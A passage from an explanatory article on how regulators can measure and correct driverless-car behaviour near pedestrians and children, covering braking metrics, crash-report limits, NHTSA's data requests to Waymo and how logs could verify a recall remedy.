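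where s is the distance to the person, v the car's speed and t its reaction time. At 30 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 s, someone who steps out 12 m ahead requires braking of 3.7 m/s², and someone 8 m ahead requires 6.3. A regulator might count every case above 5. If a fleet had one per 10,000 miles (an invented rate), 2 million miles a week would produce 200, give or take 14 by chance. An update that raised the rate by a fifth would stand out within a week or two, long before anybody was injured.

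This measure misses intimidation. In Noe Valley, for example, a car alarmed a father even though it probably never needed to brake hard. To count such cases, the software would also have to flag people who suddenly stop, jump back or start running when the car moves towards them. Some people will do this for other reasons, such as running for a bus, so the count alone means little, but a sharp rise after an update would be worth investigating.

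### From a record to a repair

Each kind of record has its own blind spot, so a regulator needs several.

| Record | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Injuries and more serious damage | People who jumped clear |
| Police citations | Violations that an officer or camera recorded | Violations that nobody saw |
| Complaints | Fright, and legal but inconsiderate driving | People who don't know whom to tell |
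| Cameras on school buses | Cars that pass the bus illegally | Everything away from the bus |
| The cars' own logs | Encounters with everyone the sensors detected | People the sensors missed |

Crash reports would be more useful with some modest changes. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents by hand, because companies file several reports on the same crash. They recommend marking one main record per crash, using the injury scale police already use, and stating who or what was driving just before the impact. Most importantly, they want every company to report its mileage by month and place, because outsiders can't calculate crash rates without it.

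California made citations easier in 2026 by adopting rules that let police cite the companies themselves, according to Maxwell. In Austin, the evidence of incidents came from cameras on the buses (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). A city without such cameras might have had just as many incidents without knowing about them.

After a serious case, NHTSA can demand much more. The public copy of Waymo's reply on Santa Monica includes the agency's questions. NHTSA asked for complaints from bystanders, citations from school districts, and the number of times each car had driven through a school zone, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. For each reported crash, it asked for video starting 30 seconds before contact, the car's planned path, and its predictions of what other people would do. Thirty seconds would just have covered the 25 that KitKat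 spent under the car. NHTSA also asked how the cars recognise children and groups of children, and what changes Waymo had made or planned. The public copy contains none of the answers, so other developers and parents can't learn from them.

The effect of the UN duty to report serious events will depend on what authorities count as serious. The Santa Monica collision would presumably qualify and the Noe Valley stop probably would not, although both are evidence of how a car behaves near children.

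A record helps only if it changes the software. For Santa Monica, Waymo could proceed like this:

1. Search the logs for every time a car passed stationary vehicles near a school at drop-off or closing time, and note its speed and distance from them.
2. Simulate a child stepping out at different points in each of those passes, and count how many the car would hit.
3. Change the rule, for instance to 10 mph beside any queue near a school at those hours, whether or not a 15 mph sign applies.
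4. Repeat the first two steps on new drives after the update.

If the original behaviour amounts to a safety defect, American law requires a recall. The company designs the remedy and reports when it has finished installing it, but that doesn't establish that the remedy works. The school bus recall is an example. Blad counts 23 school bus incidents in Austin by late January, and the NTSB describes one from 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

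Waymo could have used its logs to test the remedy sooner. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week and had been illegally passing one in 500, they would have committed about four violations a week. Three weeks without a violation would be almost impossible unless the update had helped. By the rule of three, zero violations in those 6,000 encounters would also mean, with 95% confidence, that the cars now fail less than once in 2,000.
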